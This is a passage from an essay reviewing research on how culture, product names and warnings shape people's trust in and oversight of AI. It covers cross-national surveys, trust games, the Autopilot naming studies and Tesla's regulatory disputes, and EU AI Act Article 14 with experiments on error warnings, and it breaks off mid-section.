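In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) contrast the "cold, rational machine" of American fiction with *Sayonara* (2015), a Japanese film in which a robot reads poems to a dying woman. They connect the American machine with a European American idea of the person as a free individual who controls the outside world. In this view, a machine with feelings is frightening because it blurs the line between people and things. If they are right, the hyper-rational machine is mainly a Western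 figure. But this is their interpretation, and they didn't count stories from different countries.

Anthropology News describes attempts by some Japanese engineers to give companion robots, such as Sony's robot dog aibo, a sense of *kokoro*, or heart. White and Katsuno (2022) compare the Japanese and Western traditions of building emotion into machines in *Artificial emotional intelligence beyond East and West*. As the title suggests, they don't think the world divides neatly into East and West.

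*Imagining AI* (2023), a collection edited by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, makes the division harder to defend. Its 25 chapters cover many traditions, including Chinese philosophy and science fiction and the work of the Indian writer and film-maker Satyajit Ray. The robot servant in Ray's story "Anukul" is neither unemotional nor safe. It correctly tells a visitor that he is singing the wrong words to a song, and when he slaps it, it kills him with an electric shock.

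Chinese stories about machines are much older. According to Urbanomic's *Fleeting Forces and Clever Machinations*, descriptions of self-driving carriages and mechanical spy birds in the Warring States period (475–221 BCE) raised worries about destruction beyond human control. In the *Liezi*, a Daoist text, an inventor shows a king an automaton that sings, dances and winks at the royal concubines. It seems to have so much feeling that the king nearly has the inventor executed, until the inventor takes it apart to prove that it is only leather, wood and glue.

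Song argues in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* that Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism help explain why some Chinese philosophers are less alarmed about AI than Western ones. A Big Think article replies that early followers of these schools often condemned machines. These traditions are broad enough to support either conclusion, so they don't predict attitudes very well.

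Japanese fiction also has hyper-rational machines. In the animated series *Psycho-Pass* (2012), the public believes that a computer system can judge impartially who is likely to commit a crime, and police guns fire only when the system approves. But the system fails to recognise certain killers and turns out to be made of human brains. Like *2001*, the series introduces a supposedly infallible machine, then shows that it makes mistakes and has human faults. Such machines are therefore not exclusive to Western fiction, though they may be more common there.

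### Early surveys of attitudes to robots

Christoph Bartneck and colleagues tested the stereotype that Japanese people love robots in *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo...* (2007). They surveyed 467 people from seven countries. Americans had the most positive attitudes and Mexicans the most negative, while the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. About half the participants came from online communities for owners and fans of Aibo, a robot dog, and they were more positive than the rest. The results of such comparisons can therefore depend on which people researchers recruit, as well as where.

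In *Does Japan really have robot mania?* (2009), Karl MacDorman and colleagues compared academic staff at a Japanese and an American university. They asked questions and also used tests that infer associations from how quickly people sort words and pictures. Such tests make it harder to give socially desirable answers. The Japanese staff had much more experience with robots, yet both groups associated pleasant things more strongly with humans than with robots, and weapons more strongly with robots.

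A later review of 50 studies found that people in Japan and South Korea had more exposure to robots than people in Western countries but saw them less positively. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) describes the review and mentions, as one possible reason, that people who meet real robots have more realistic expectations of them.

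### What people want from an ideal AI

Ge and colleagues asked 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people to imagine an ideal AI for a job such as running a home, teaching or finding faults on an assembly line. Respondents chose between pairs of descriptions and rated how important it was for people to control the AI and to feel connected to it.

| | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
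|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted AI to have feelings | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Wanted AI to have autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Wanted AI to act differently in different situations | 33% | 40% | 89% |
| Importance of control (1–5) | 4.2 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Importance of connection (1–5) | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.8 |

The ratings in the last two rows follow from the published overall averages and the differences between groups.

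About three-quarters of the European Americans preferred an AI without feelings, so many Americans would choose the kind of unemotional machine that American films warn about. Telling an overseer that a system is purely logical might reassure someone in the United States and put off someone in China. But the respondents were describing an AI they would like, not one they thought existed, and none of them used one.

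The groups differed in age as well as culture. The Chinese respondents were nearly nine years younger on average than the European Americans. Across the whole sample, people with higher household incomes were more likely to want an active AI with feelings (a correlation of 0.25).

Even if culture explains the whole difference in attitudes toward AI between countries, stories may not be the cause. Ge and colleagues think that people's ideas about the self and its surroundings shape what they want from AI. In their pilot study, Chinese respondents were more likely than Americans to prefer that the environment influence the person, rather than the reverse. The same ideas could shape the films a country makes, so its films and attitudes would match even if the films had no effect on the attitudes.

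*Cultural Variation in Attitudes Toward Social Chatbots* (Folk, Wu and Heine, 2025) found a similar pattern in two studies with 1,659 people in total. In the first, students with an East Asian background expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot, compared with a human, more than students with a European background did, and were less uncomfortable with the idea of someone else bonding with one. Their stronger tendency to see human qualities in technology partly explained the difference. PsyPost reports that exposure to social chatbots didn't fully explain it, and that participants were responding to imagined rather than real conversations.

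Feeling comfortable with a machine is different from thinking it is right. *How Human-like Behavior of Service Robot Affects Social Distance* reports an experiment in which Chinese participants saw a service robot as warmer and more human-like than American participants did, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in how competent they thought it was. The competence result is more relevant to oversight, because an overseer's decisions should depend mainly on competence.

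### Cooperation in Japan and the United States

Karpus and colleagues measured behaviour instead of attitudes. They recruited 600 people in Japan in 2021 and compared them with 604 Americans from an earlier study. Each person played one round of an economic game, for money, with either a human or an AI.

In one game, the Trust game, the first player can either end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 points for themselves with nothing for the first player. The table shows how many people cooperated in each role.

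| | Japan, with a human | Japan, with an AI | US, with a human | US, with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player | 68% | 79% | 74% | 78% |
| Second player | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |

Americans were much more willing to take advantage of an AI than of a human, while the difference in Japan was small enough to be due to chance. These results are for the second player, who decides whether to repay an AI that has already cooperated and so doesn't need to trust it. The first player does need to trust the AI, and in that role the two countries were almost identical, at 79% and 78%.

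The experiment therefore shows a difference in how people treat machines, not in how far they trust them. It also differs from oversight, because Karpus and colleagues deliberately excluded AI that people use as a tool for their own goals. They told participants that their AI was being developed to be sensitive to the outcomes of its decisions, much as people are.

Guilt may explain some of the difference. On a scale from 0 to 6, people who had exploited an AI reported an average guilt of 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. Japanese participants don't seem to use rating scales differently in general, because they chose the extremes as readily as Americans after games in which both sides had cooperated. But people gave the ratings after playing, so the guilt may not have caused their choices.

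Karpus and colleagues say that exploitation of AI is "absent in Japan", a stronger claim than their data support. By their own estimate, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting a gap of the size they observed in Japan. They have better evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States, though it comes mostly from the Trust game. In their other game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, the countries didn't differ reliably.

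The result may not extend to the rest of East Asia either. Karpus and colleagues cite a study in which people in China considered it more acceptable to mistreat automated vehicles than human-driven ones. They also point out that they use "culture" to mean only the country where someone lives, so language, economics or politics could explain their findings.

### Trust in 47 countries

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries. The University of Melbourne ran the survey with the accounting and consulting firm KPMG between November 2024 and January 2025. The researchers measured trust by asking people how willing they were to rely on AI output and to share information with AI systems.

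| | India | China | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to trust AI | 76% | 68% | 41% | 28% |
| AI is trustworthy (1–7) | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Had some AI training | 64% | 64% | 28% | 21% |
| Current safeguards are adequate (1–7) | 5.3 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Average age of sample | 38 | 42 | 50 | 53 |
| University-educated share of sample | 87% | 76% | 56% | 57% |

In these results, a country's income predicts trust in AI better than whether it is in the East or the West. In emerging economies, 57% of people were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. One possible reason is that people in fast-growing economies expect to gain more from a new technology. Japan's average trust score, 3.5 out of 7, is the same as that of France and Germany, and well below China's 5.0.

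The change over time is even harder to explain with stories. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of people in Japan willing to rely on AI fell from 43% to 21%. The researchers surveyed different people each time, so some of the drop may reflect who took part. But a tradition of friendly robots dating from the 1950s can hardly have lost half its influence in two years. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people in general became more cautious as they gained experience with AI and saw its limitations.

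However, experience doesn't always lower trust. The two countries in the table with the most AI training also had the highest trust. Training may make people more confident in AI, or people who already like AI may be more likely to seek training. Taking a course is also a different kind of experience from using a chatbot for months and seeing it make things up.

Confidence in institutions is another possible explanation. In the researchers' statistical model, the strongest predictor of trust combined how adequate people thought the safeguards were with their confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI. Someone who thinks regulators will catch bad systems has a reason to trust AI that is unrelated to films. But the survey measured everything at one time, and Gillespie and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about cause.

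The samples also make comparisons harder. In India, 87% of respondents had a degree, a far higher share than in the country as a whole. Adjusting for age and education did not remove the differences between countries, but people who join online panels in India may still be wealthier, more urban and keener on technology than other Indians with the same education.

People in different countries may also use rating scales differently. Some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey, and others prefer the middle of the scale. One rough check is whether a country's ratings are high for everything. Indians rated the benefits of AI higher than Americans did (4.0 against 3.1 out of 5) but rated its risks the same (3.4). A simple habit of agreeing would have raised both ratings, so it probably doesn't explain most of the difference in trust.

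The wording of a survey question can change how worried a country appears to be about AI. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, cite a survey from spring 2025 in which only 28% of people in Japan were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 50% of Americans. In the Melbourne survey, 70% of people in Japan felt at least moderately worried. Both results can be true because someone can be worried and equally excited. But a researcher who saw only one survey could describe Japan as relaxed or anxious about AI, depending on which one.

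### Email drafts in two languages

The experiment by Sakai and colleagues shows how much behaviour can differ from survey answers. They asked full-time employees in Japan and the United States to write three emails to a boss, such as a request for leave at short notice. Participants wrote the first email without AI. For the other two, they could request an AI draft and then edit or ignore it. One draft was direct, and the other was indirect and apologetic, a style more typical of Japanese workplaces.

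The main analysis covered the 86 Japanese and 89 American participants who opened both drafts. The researchers measured reliance as the share of words in the final email that came from the draft:

| | Draft in own country's style | Draft in the other style |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese participants | 90.4% | 86.9% |
| American participants | 94.5% | 93.7% |

Japanese participants kept significantly more of the draft that matched their usual style. Americans showed no significant difference, perhaps because they kept nearly everything in both cases. Sakai and colleagues also suggest that a mismatch is riskier for Japanese workers, whose bosses may be offended by an email that is too blunt, than for Americans, for whom an email that is too polite does little harm.

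Japanese and American participants both sent emails that were mostly the AI's work, even when the style was foreign to them. With the direct draft, Japanese participants used 3.7 fewer markers of politeness and indirectness per 100 words than when they had written alone, which is a small difference. Americans used 4.9 more with the apologetic draft.

The table includes only people who opened both drafts, which makes Americans appear to have relied on AI more. Among the Japanese participants, 97% opened both, compared with 64% of the Americans. If an unopened draft counts as zero reliance, the averages become roughly 86% for Japan and between 60% and 70% for the United States. Few people in Japan say they are willing to rely on AI, yet nearly all the Japanese participants used it and kept most of what it wrote.

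This doesn't prove that the survey answers were wrong. People who sign up for paid online studies are probably more comfortable with technology than the public, and a polite email to a boss may be more work to write in Japanese. The drafts also had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show who relied on AI too much.

It does show that language can affect reliance without any difference in beliefs about machines. People in one country could accept an AI more than people in another because its writing sounds right to them. Language also complicates an earlier experiment that Sakai and colleagues cite, in which Indian participants accepted 25% of an AI's writing suggestions and Americans accepted 19%. The difference fits India's higher trust in the Melbourne survey, but people who are less comfortable in the language of a task also have more reason to accept help with it.

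### Separating stories from countries

None of these teams chose which stories people saw, so none can separate the effect of stories from that of income, experience, institutions, language or answering habits. More countries and better statistical adjustments would help only a little, because these differences tend to occur together. A study of people with different family backgrounds in the same country, like the students in the first study by Folk and colleagues, can keep the language and institutions the same, but it still can't isolate the effect of stories because families pass on much else too.

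A better design would randomly assign stories within each country. In both Japan and the United States, some people would get a story about a friendly robot, some about a rebellious one, and some about a machine that never errs. Everyone would then get the same AI advice. Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft task, which has already been used in Japan, China and the United States, would suit this design because it relies on pictures. Differences in income or institutions couldn't explain a difference between two randomly assigned groups in the same country.

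Testing whether a story affects people differently in two countries would take a very large sample. Suppose people accept about half of the AI's advice, and a story raises acceptance by five percentage points in one country and not at all in the other. With one decision per person, researchers would need about 3,100 people in each of four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Several decisions per person would reduce that number, but the total would probably still be in the thousands.

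To estimate how much of the gap between two countries comes from stories, researchers would need to know both how strongly stories affect people and how much exposure differs. Suppose that people in one country accept AI advice 10 percentage points more often than people in another, and have seen three more seasons of friendly-robot television on average. If each season raises acceptance by one point, and the effects add up and last, stories account for three of the ten points. The surveys measure neither the effect of each season nor the difference in exposure.

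Television schedules might provide better evidence on long exposure. If a robot series reached some regions of a country years before others, researchers could compare people within that country who did and didn't grow up with it. The comparison would work only if the timing was unrelated to local wealth or interest in technology. It would also have to use older series, because streaming services now often release new ones everywhere on the same day.

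## Driver-assistance systems and the names they are sold under

A driver who lets a car steer itself is overseeing an automated system, with very little time to act. Many new cars can control their speed and lane position at once, which puts them at Level 2 on the industry's scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a car that drives itself everywhere). At Level 2, the driver must watch the road throughout and be ready to take over. A loan officer can set aside a doubtful recommendation for a few hours, but a driver may have to take back control without notice, in a car that covers about 27 metres every second at 60 miles per hour.

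The driver also approves what the car does by doing nothing, rather than by accepting or rejecting separate outputs, so the typical mistake is failing to brake or steer because no alarm has sounded. A driver who believes the car reacts to vehicles alongside it has less reason to watch for one drifting over. By the time it is clear that the car isn't reacting, the driver may have only a second or two to respond.

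A product's name is often the first thing a driver learns about a driver-assistance system. The name is even shorter than the chatbot descriptions in the framing experiments, but it can still affect what people think they can safely do.

### Five names over the telephone

*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a 2018 telephone survey in which the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, asked 2,005 American drivers about the names of five Level 2 systems. Each driver answered questions about two of the names, chosen at random, so about 800 people judged each one. According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), the interviewers did not mention the car brands or say how the systems worked.

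In the survey, 48% of respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using a system called Autopilot. InsideEVs reports figures of 33% for Nissan's ProPilot Assist and 27% for Cadillac's Super Cruise. More respondents also thought each of the other behaviours in the survey would be safe with Autopilot than with any other system. Six percent thought it would be safe to nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other systems.

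The names misled drivers about which system they could use hands-free. Drivers were much more likely to approve of taking their hands off the wheel with Autopilot than with Super Cruise, even though only Super Cruise's maker allowed it. Tesla's manual described Autopilot's steering as a hands-on feature. Super Cruise used a camera to check where drivers were looking, so it was the only one of the five systems that didn't warn them to keep their hands on the wheel.

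Random assignment makes it very likely that the names caused these differences, but a name also reminds people of what they have already heard about the product. Some respondents must have known that Autopilot was Tesla's, and may have been thinking of news reports or the company's promises. The survey also measured only beliefs, mostly among people who had never driven a car with such a system.

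### One car with two presentations

In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) gave people a sales pitch for a system and then had them drive with it. For the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American charity, they recruited 90 drivers from the Washington area who had never used a Level 2 system. Everyone drove the same Cadillac with Super Cruise, with its logos hidden. The researchers told half the participants that the system was called AutonoDrive and the other half that it was called DriveAssist.

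Within each half, people learned about the system from a printed guide, a video or a demonstration on the road. Both versions contained the same safety information and nothing false, but they differed in emphasis. The AutonoDrive guide showed a smiling driver with both hands behind the head, while the DriveAssist guide showed hands resting in the lap near the wheel. The narrator of the AutonoDrive video sounded energetic most of the time but read the system's limitations quickly and flatly.

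After this training, 88 of the 90 correctly answered that they could let go of the wheel but had to watch the road and be ready to act at all times. Nevertheless, in seven of 18 driving situations, the AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident that the car would cope. The group was also significantly more confident that it would avoid a crash in all eight potential collisions, such as one with a deer walking toward the lane. In most of those eight cases, the system probably wouldn't have done enough without the driver. The AutonoDrive group was also more willing to eat or hold a phone conversation at the wheel.

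Participants then drove about 31 miles on a quiet motorway with a researcher in the passenger seat and answered many of the same questions again.

| | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| **Beliefs after the drive** | | |
| Knew the system doesn't respond to vehicles alongside | 84% | 44% |
| Knew it doesn't respond to vehicles behind | 89% | 69% |
| Thought the name made it sound more capable than it is | 11% | 42% |
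| **Behaviour during the drive** | | |
| Time with both hands away from the wheel | 77% | 88% |
| Time with feet away from the pedals | 54% | 70% |
| Took more than 5 seconds to retake the wheel | 6% | 23% |

The differences in hand and foot position show that the presentation affected behaviour as well as beliefs. Because Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, they aren't evidence that anyone drove badly.

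The last row comes closer to measuring oversight. Near the halfway point, the car reached the end of the road section it could handle and returned control with a beep and a flashing red light. The 76 drivers in this analysis took an average of 2.7 seconds to respond. The slowest took 12 seconds, long enough for a car to travel about 320 metres at 60 miles per hour.

For their main test, Singer and Jenness had set the limit for a safe response at 4 seconds, and by that standard the two groups didn't differ significantly (p = 0.22). An experiment would need about 65 people in each group to reliably detect a real difference even as large as the gap at 5 seconds. The researcher in the car could also tell slow drivers to take the wheel. This cut the longest responses short, and some drivers may have been waiting for the instruction. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the AutonoDrive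 presentation made people worse at taking over.

A German simulator experiment by Körber, Baseler and Bengler, which Singer and Jenness summarise, did find such an effect. Participants received introductory material that either raised or lowered their trust in a more automated car (Level 3, which drives itself under limited conditions and may ask the driver to take over). Those in the high-trust group looked away from the road more, responded more slowly in an emergency and were more likely to crash. This is better evidence that a description can lead to worse outcomes, although people may take more risks in a simulator, where a crash can't hurt them.

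Neither experiment isolates the effect of a name. The word "AutonoDrive" came with different photographs, a different tone of voice and a more enthusiastic demonstrator, any of which could have caused the difference between the groups. Many people in the AutonoDrive group recognised that the name was an exaggeration, yet the group still overestimated what the car could do.

### Tesla's Autopilot

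The 2024 report on automation bias by Kahn and colleagues, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses Tesla as its example of a gap between what drivers think a system can do and what it can do. The American road safety regulator examined nearly a thousand crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a role. It also concluded that the design of Tesla's Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged.

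In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update. The update made alerts more prominent and could suspend the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Kahn and colleagues point out that the update included no training, and that drivers could easily ignore the written summary. The crash findings concern misuse and design, so they can't show how many drivers misunderstood the name.

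In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted a judge's conclusion that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and broke state law (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars. The DMV put the manufacturing suspension on permanent hold and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" before it would suspend the licence to sell cars.

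Tesla complied, and the California DMV announced on February 17, 2026, in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, that the company had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

Tesla also sued to overturn the ruling. KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026) quotes its argument that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing repeated statements that they don't make the car autonomous. Tesla added that the DMV had called no consumers as witnesses. However, Electrek, a news site openly critical of the lawsuit, reports that the names at least partly confused about a third of buyers in a poll that Tesla presented in the case.

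In October 2026, Tesla renamed its Full Self-Driving system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe but kept the old name in the United States, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*. A week later, an American appeals court stopped California buyers from suing as a group over Tesla's claims about its self-driving hardware. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that the buyers couldn't show that all of them had seen the statement in question. The court didn't decide whether the advertising was false.

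Tesla had already published a survey of its German customers in its defence in 2016, after German regulators called the name Autopilot misleading. Korosec (2016) describes the survey in *Tesla to Germany*. According to Tesla's summary, 98% understood that they had to keep control of the car, and 7% said the name had made them believe it was fully autonomous. The question about control came straight after one that reminded owners of the on-screen warning, which made the right answer fairly obvious.

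Even if the 98% is accurate, drivers who know that they must pay attention can still be wrong about where the danger will come from. In the AAA experiment, the same share of people (88 of 90) knew that they had to supervise the car, but many of them still thought it could respond to vehicles that it couldn't detect.

### Uneventful miles

A system that drives smoothly may make people inattentive whatever it is called. Kahn and colleagues describe a 2016 email in which Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, praised Autopilot after testing it. McNeill had become so comfortable that he missed motorway exits while absorbed in emails and calls, and he admitted that this was "not a recommended use". He presumably knew what the system could do, so a misleading name is unlikely to explain his inattention.

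The AAA experiment also supports this view. The researchers analysed four two-minute stretches. In the first, the DriveAssist group had their hands away from the wheel 61% of the time and the AutonoDrive group 81%. The averages for all four stretches imply averages of about 82% and 90% for the last three, so the gap shrank from 20 percentage points to about 8. Within half an hour, the DriveAssist group were letting go of the wheel about as much as the AutonoDrive group had at the start.

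Beliefs changed in a similar way. Before the drive, 27% of the DriveAssist group wrongly thought that the system would slow down for a tight curve if the set speed was too high. Afterwards, 62% did. The AutonoDrive group was more confident than the DriveAssist group about all eight potential collisions before the drive, but significantly more confident about only three afterwards, because the DriveAssist group had become more confident while the AutonoDrive group hadn't changed significantly. Most participants encountered nothing on the drive that tested these beliefs.

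A drive without incident is very weak evidence that a car is safe. Suppose one system needs the driver to take over once every 1,000 miles on average and another once every 10,000 miles, and a driver thinks the car is equally likely to have either. After 31 miles without incident, the probability that it has the better system should rise from 50% to only 51%. Even after 500 miles, it should be only 61%. Drivers who become much more confident after half an hour are concluding far more than the drive supports.

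Experience can correct drivers' false ideas about a system if they encounter its failures. In a 2013 simulator study by Beggiato and Krems, 51 people read different descriptions of adaptive cruise control and then made three trips over six weeks. Their beliefs became more accurate, and the people whose description had left out the system's problems ended up trusting it least. In a later study, 15 people made ten drives on a real road and tended to forget the limitations they had learned about in training but never encountered.

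Surveys of regular users also suggest that a system's name affects them less than it affects beginners. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (2024) covered about 200 users each of Super Cruise, ProPILOT Assist and Autopilot. According to a passage that The Autopian quotes, more than half of Super Cruise users were comfortable not watching the road while the system drove, compared with about 40% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users. In the telephone survey, where people knew only the names, they had considered Super Cruise less suitable for hands-free driving than either of the other two.

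The two surveys asked different questions of different people, and the systems differ in more than their names. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, and its television commercials showed drivers clapping along to a song, according to IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*. Super Cruise and Autopilot stop steering when the driver turns the wheel, whereas ProPILOT Assist stays on. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* suggests that sharing the steering, as ProPILOT Assist does, makes drivers more attentive. Design and advertising could therefore explain the results even if the names had no effect.

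On this evidence, a system's name probably matters most before the first drive and during the first few miles, while uneventful driving matters more later. The two can also reinforce each other, because a driver who expects more of a car may use the system on harder roads, and each trip without a problem then seems to confirm the expectation. If the name matters mainly at the start, a more modest one would help new drivers but do little for someone who has already had months of smooth trips.

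### From a name to a wider story

A name can draw on ideas that people already have. "Autopilot" suggests an airliner that flies itself, although trained pilots supervise the autopilot in a real airliner. The telephone survey therefore gives some support to the idea that people use familiar associations to judge a machine they know little about. This is one way films could affect oversight.

But none of the five names suggests a purely logical or unemotional machine. The AAA participants believed the car could handle hazards that it couldn't, and nobody asked them whether they thought it was rational. Their beliefs were about the car's competence, which is only one part of the hyper-rational depiction.

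People's general attitudes to driverless cars may also be quite different from their expectations of a particular product. Singer and Jenness cite a 2020 survey in which only 12% of Americans said they would trust a car to drive itself with them inside. Stories about machines out of control could contribute to that wariness, yet the same people might be reassured by a friendly name for the system in their own car. A seller also attaches the name to the system the driver is about to use, whereas viewers have to decide for themselves whether a film applies to their car. Findings about the effect of names therefore don't show whether films have an effect.

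A simulator experiment could test the connection more directly. Every driver would receive the same training on the same system, but its name would be an invented word, a plain technical term or the name of a fictional car such as KITT, the talking car in the television series *Knight Rider*. If drivers who knew the series took over from the system later when it was called KITT, and drivers who didn't know the series showed no such difference, the story would be a more likely explanation than the sound of the word.

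## Designing the overseer's job: Article 14 and tested measures

A more modest product name may help a driver for the first few miles, but an employer who asks someone to check an AI's output can change much more than a name. The employer decides what overseers learn about the system's mistakes, whether they form a view before seeing its output, and which cases they review. European law will soon regulate some of these decisions. Tests of several options suggest that reminding people that AI makes mistakes is a fairly weak measure.

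### What the law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on high-risk systems, which include many that employers, lenders and police forces use, as well as AI in products such as medical devices. The text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. The overseer must be able to:

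- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it is going wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- step in and stop the system safely

Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

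The Act names only one cognitive bias, automation bias. It doesn't mention the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, although an overseer who rejected every output would be useless. Lawmakers can require a company to make people aware of a bias, but the Act doesn't show that awareness reduces mistakes, and that has to be tested empirically.

A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, according to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection firm. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

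The word "separately" matters because a belief that two checkers share can cancel much of the benefit of having two. Suppose each checker accepts 90% of right matches and 40% of wrong ones, like Overseer A in the first section. If they judge independently, both will accept 81% of the right matches and 16% of the wrong ones, which raises d′ from 1.53 to about 1.87. If their judgments correlate at 0.5, perhaps because both believe that the software hardly ever errs, both will accept 28% of the wrong matches, and d′ rises only to about 1.64.

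These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### Warnings about error

The simplest way to make people aware of an AI's mistakes is to warn them. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested this in three experiments. Participants judged from images of tissue whether patients had a made-up disease, which depended on whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI suggested an answer for each of 60 images. It was right about five of the six kinds of image and always wrong about the sixth, in which the colours were closely split, 60 to 40. Participants then judged 25 more images without the AI.

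In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. In the other two, with 198 and 243 people online, some participants read a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The table shows how often people misjudged the kind of image that the AI always got wrong.

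| | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was turned off |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | | |
| No information | 29% | 19% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| **Experiment 2** | | |
| No warning | 30% | 28% |
| General warning | 17% | 14% |
| **Experiment 3** | | |
| No warning | 35% | 24% |
| General warning | 32% | 15% |
| General warning, no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

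In the first experiment, people did best when told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. Vicente and Matute recommend stating an AI's error rate rather than its accuracy, but the difference in results between the two wordings could easily be due to chance. The "20% wrong" group did reliably better than the group given no information, but only in the second half of the AI phase.

The general warning worked well in the second experiment but barely worked in the third while the AI was on. Together, the two results suggest that the warning cut these errors by about 9 percentage points (interval roughly 1 to 16). That would be a useful gain from a couple of sentences, but even people who read the warning made far more of these errors than people who worked alone.

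The last column also shows that people kept making the AI's mistake after it was removed. In the third experiment, people who had read no warning then did significantly worse than people who had never had the AI, but people who had read the warning did not. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning kept people from picking up the AI's bias. However, the two groups that had used the AI didn't differ significantly, so the experiment only weakly supports their conclusion.

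The warnings didn't make people reject good recommendations. In the first experiment, error rates on the other kinds of image were about the same in all three groups and mostly close to zero. This is encouraging, but people could see the right answer for themselves, and on a harder task a warning might lead them to reject right and wrong outputs alike. Vicente and Matute cite a study in which a warning about bias lowered people's trust in a fair model.

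After the first experiment, in which the AI was wrong 17% of the time, participants estimated its error rate. The average estimate was 22% in the group without information, 27% in the "20% wrong" group and 35% in the "80% correct" group. Although the group without information gave the closest estimate, it followed wrong advice most often. People can evidently have a fair idea of how often an AI is wrong without knowing which of its outputs to reject.

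In Vicente and Matute's summary, earlier studies of warnings also conflict. In one study, people kept following wrong advice after researchers explained the AI's limitations. The machine video likewise made people more suspicious but not more accurate.

### When an AI's accuracy is hidden

A warning can only correct a belief that is too favourable, so its effect should depend on what people expected. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) tested this with transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American television show. In each episode, three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. Participants read five transcripts and guessed who was telling the truth. They then saw an AI's guess for each and could switch to it.

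The researchers built three advisers from real guesses by GPT-4. The advisers were right 20%, 40% and 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Only some participants learned how accurate their adviser was.

People with the worst adviser were less accurate than they had been on their own, but only when they didn't know its accuracy. Those who knew relied on the adviser less and avoided the loss. The best adviser helped people about equally whether or not they knew its accuracy. People with the middling adviser gained nothing even when they knew its accuracy, and may have lost a little when they didn't.

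Bhattacharya and colleagues also asked participants how well they expected the AI to do. They found that people relied too much on the weaker advisers because they overestimated them, whereas the best adviser performed roughly as expected. Stories about infallible machines could do the most damage when the adviser is weak, but the experiment didn't investigate where the expectations came from.

The result supports disclosing a system's accuracy when the system is worse than people think. Disclosure is less useful when people already expect about the right accuracy, as many of Vicente and Matute's participants did by the end. The worst adviser was also an extreme case. It had three contestants to choose from and was right only 20% of the time, so its choice was less likely to be right than either of the other two, and anyone who knew the figure had a good reason to ignore it. Knowing that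 a system is right 90% of the time doesn't give an overseer such a simple rule to follow.

### Too much confidence in oneself

Warnings and low accuracy figures both push people to rely less on AI. That would be a mistake if people already relied on it too little, and there is good evidence that some do. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky paid people to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web and saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had calibrated the estimates, so about 70% of the statements with an estimate of 70% were true.

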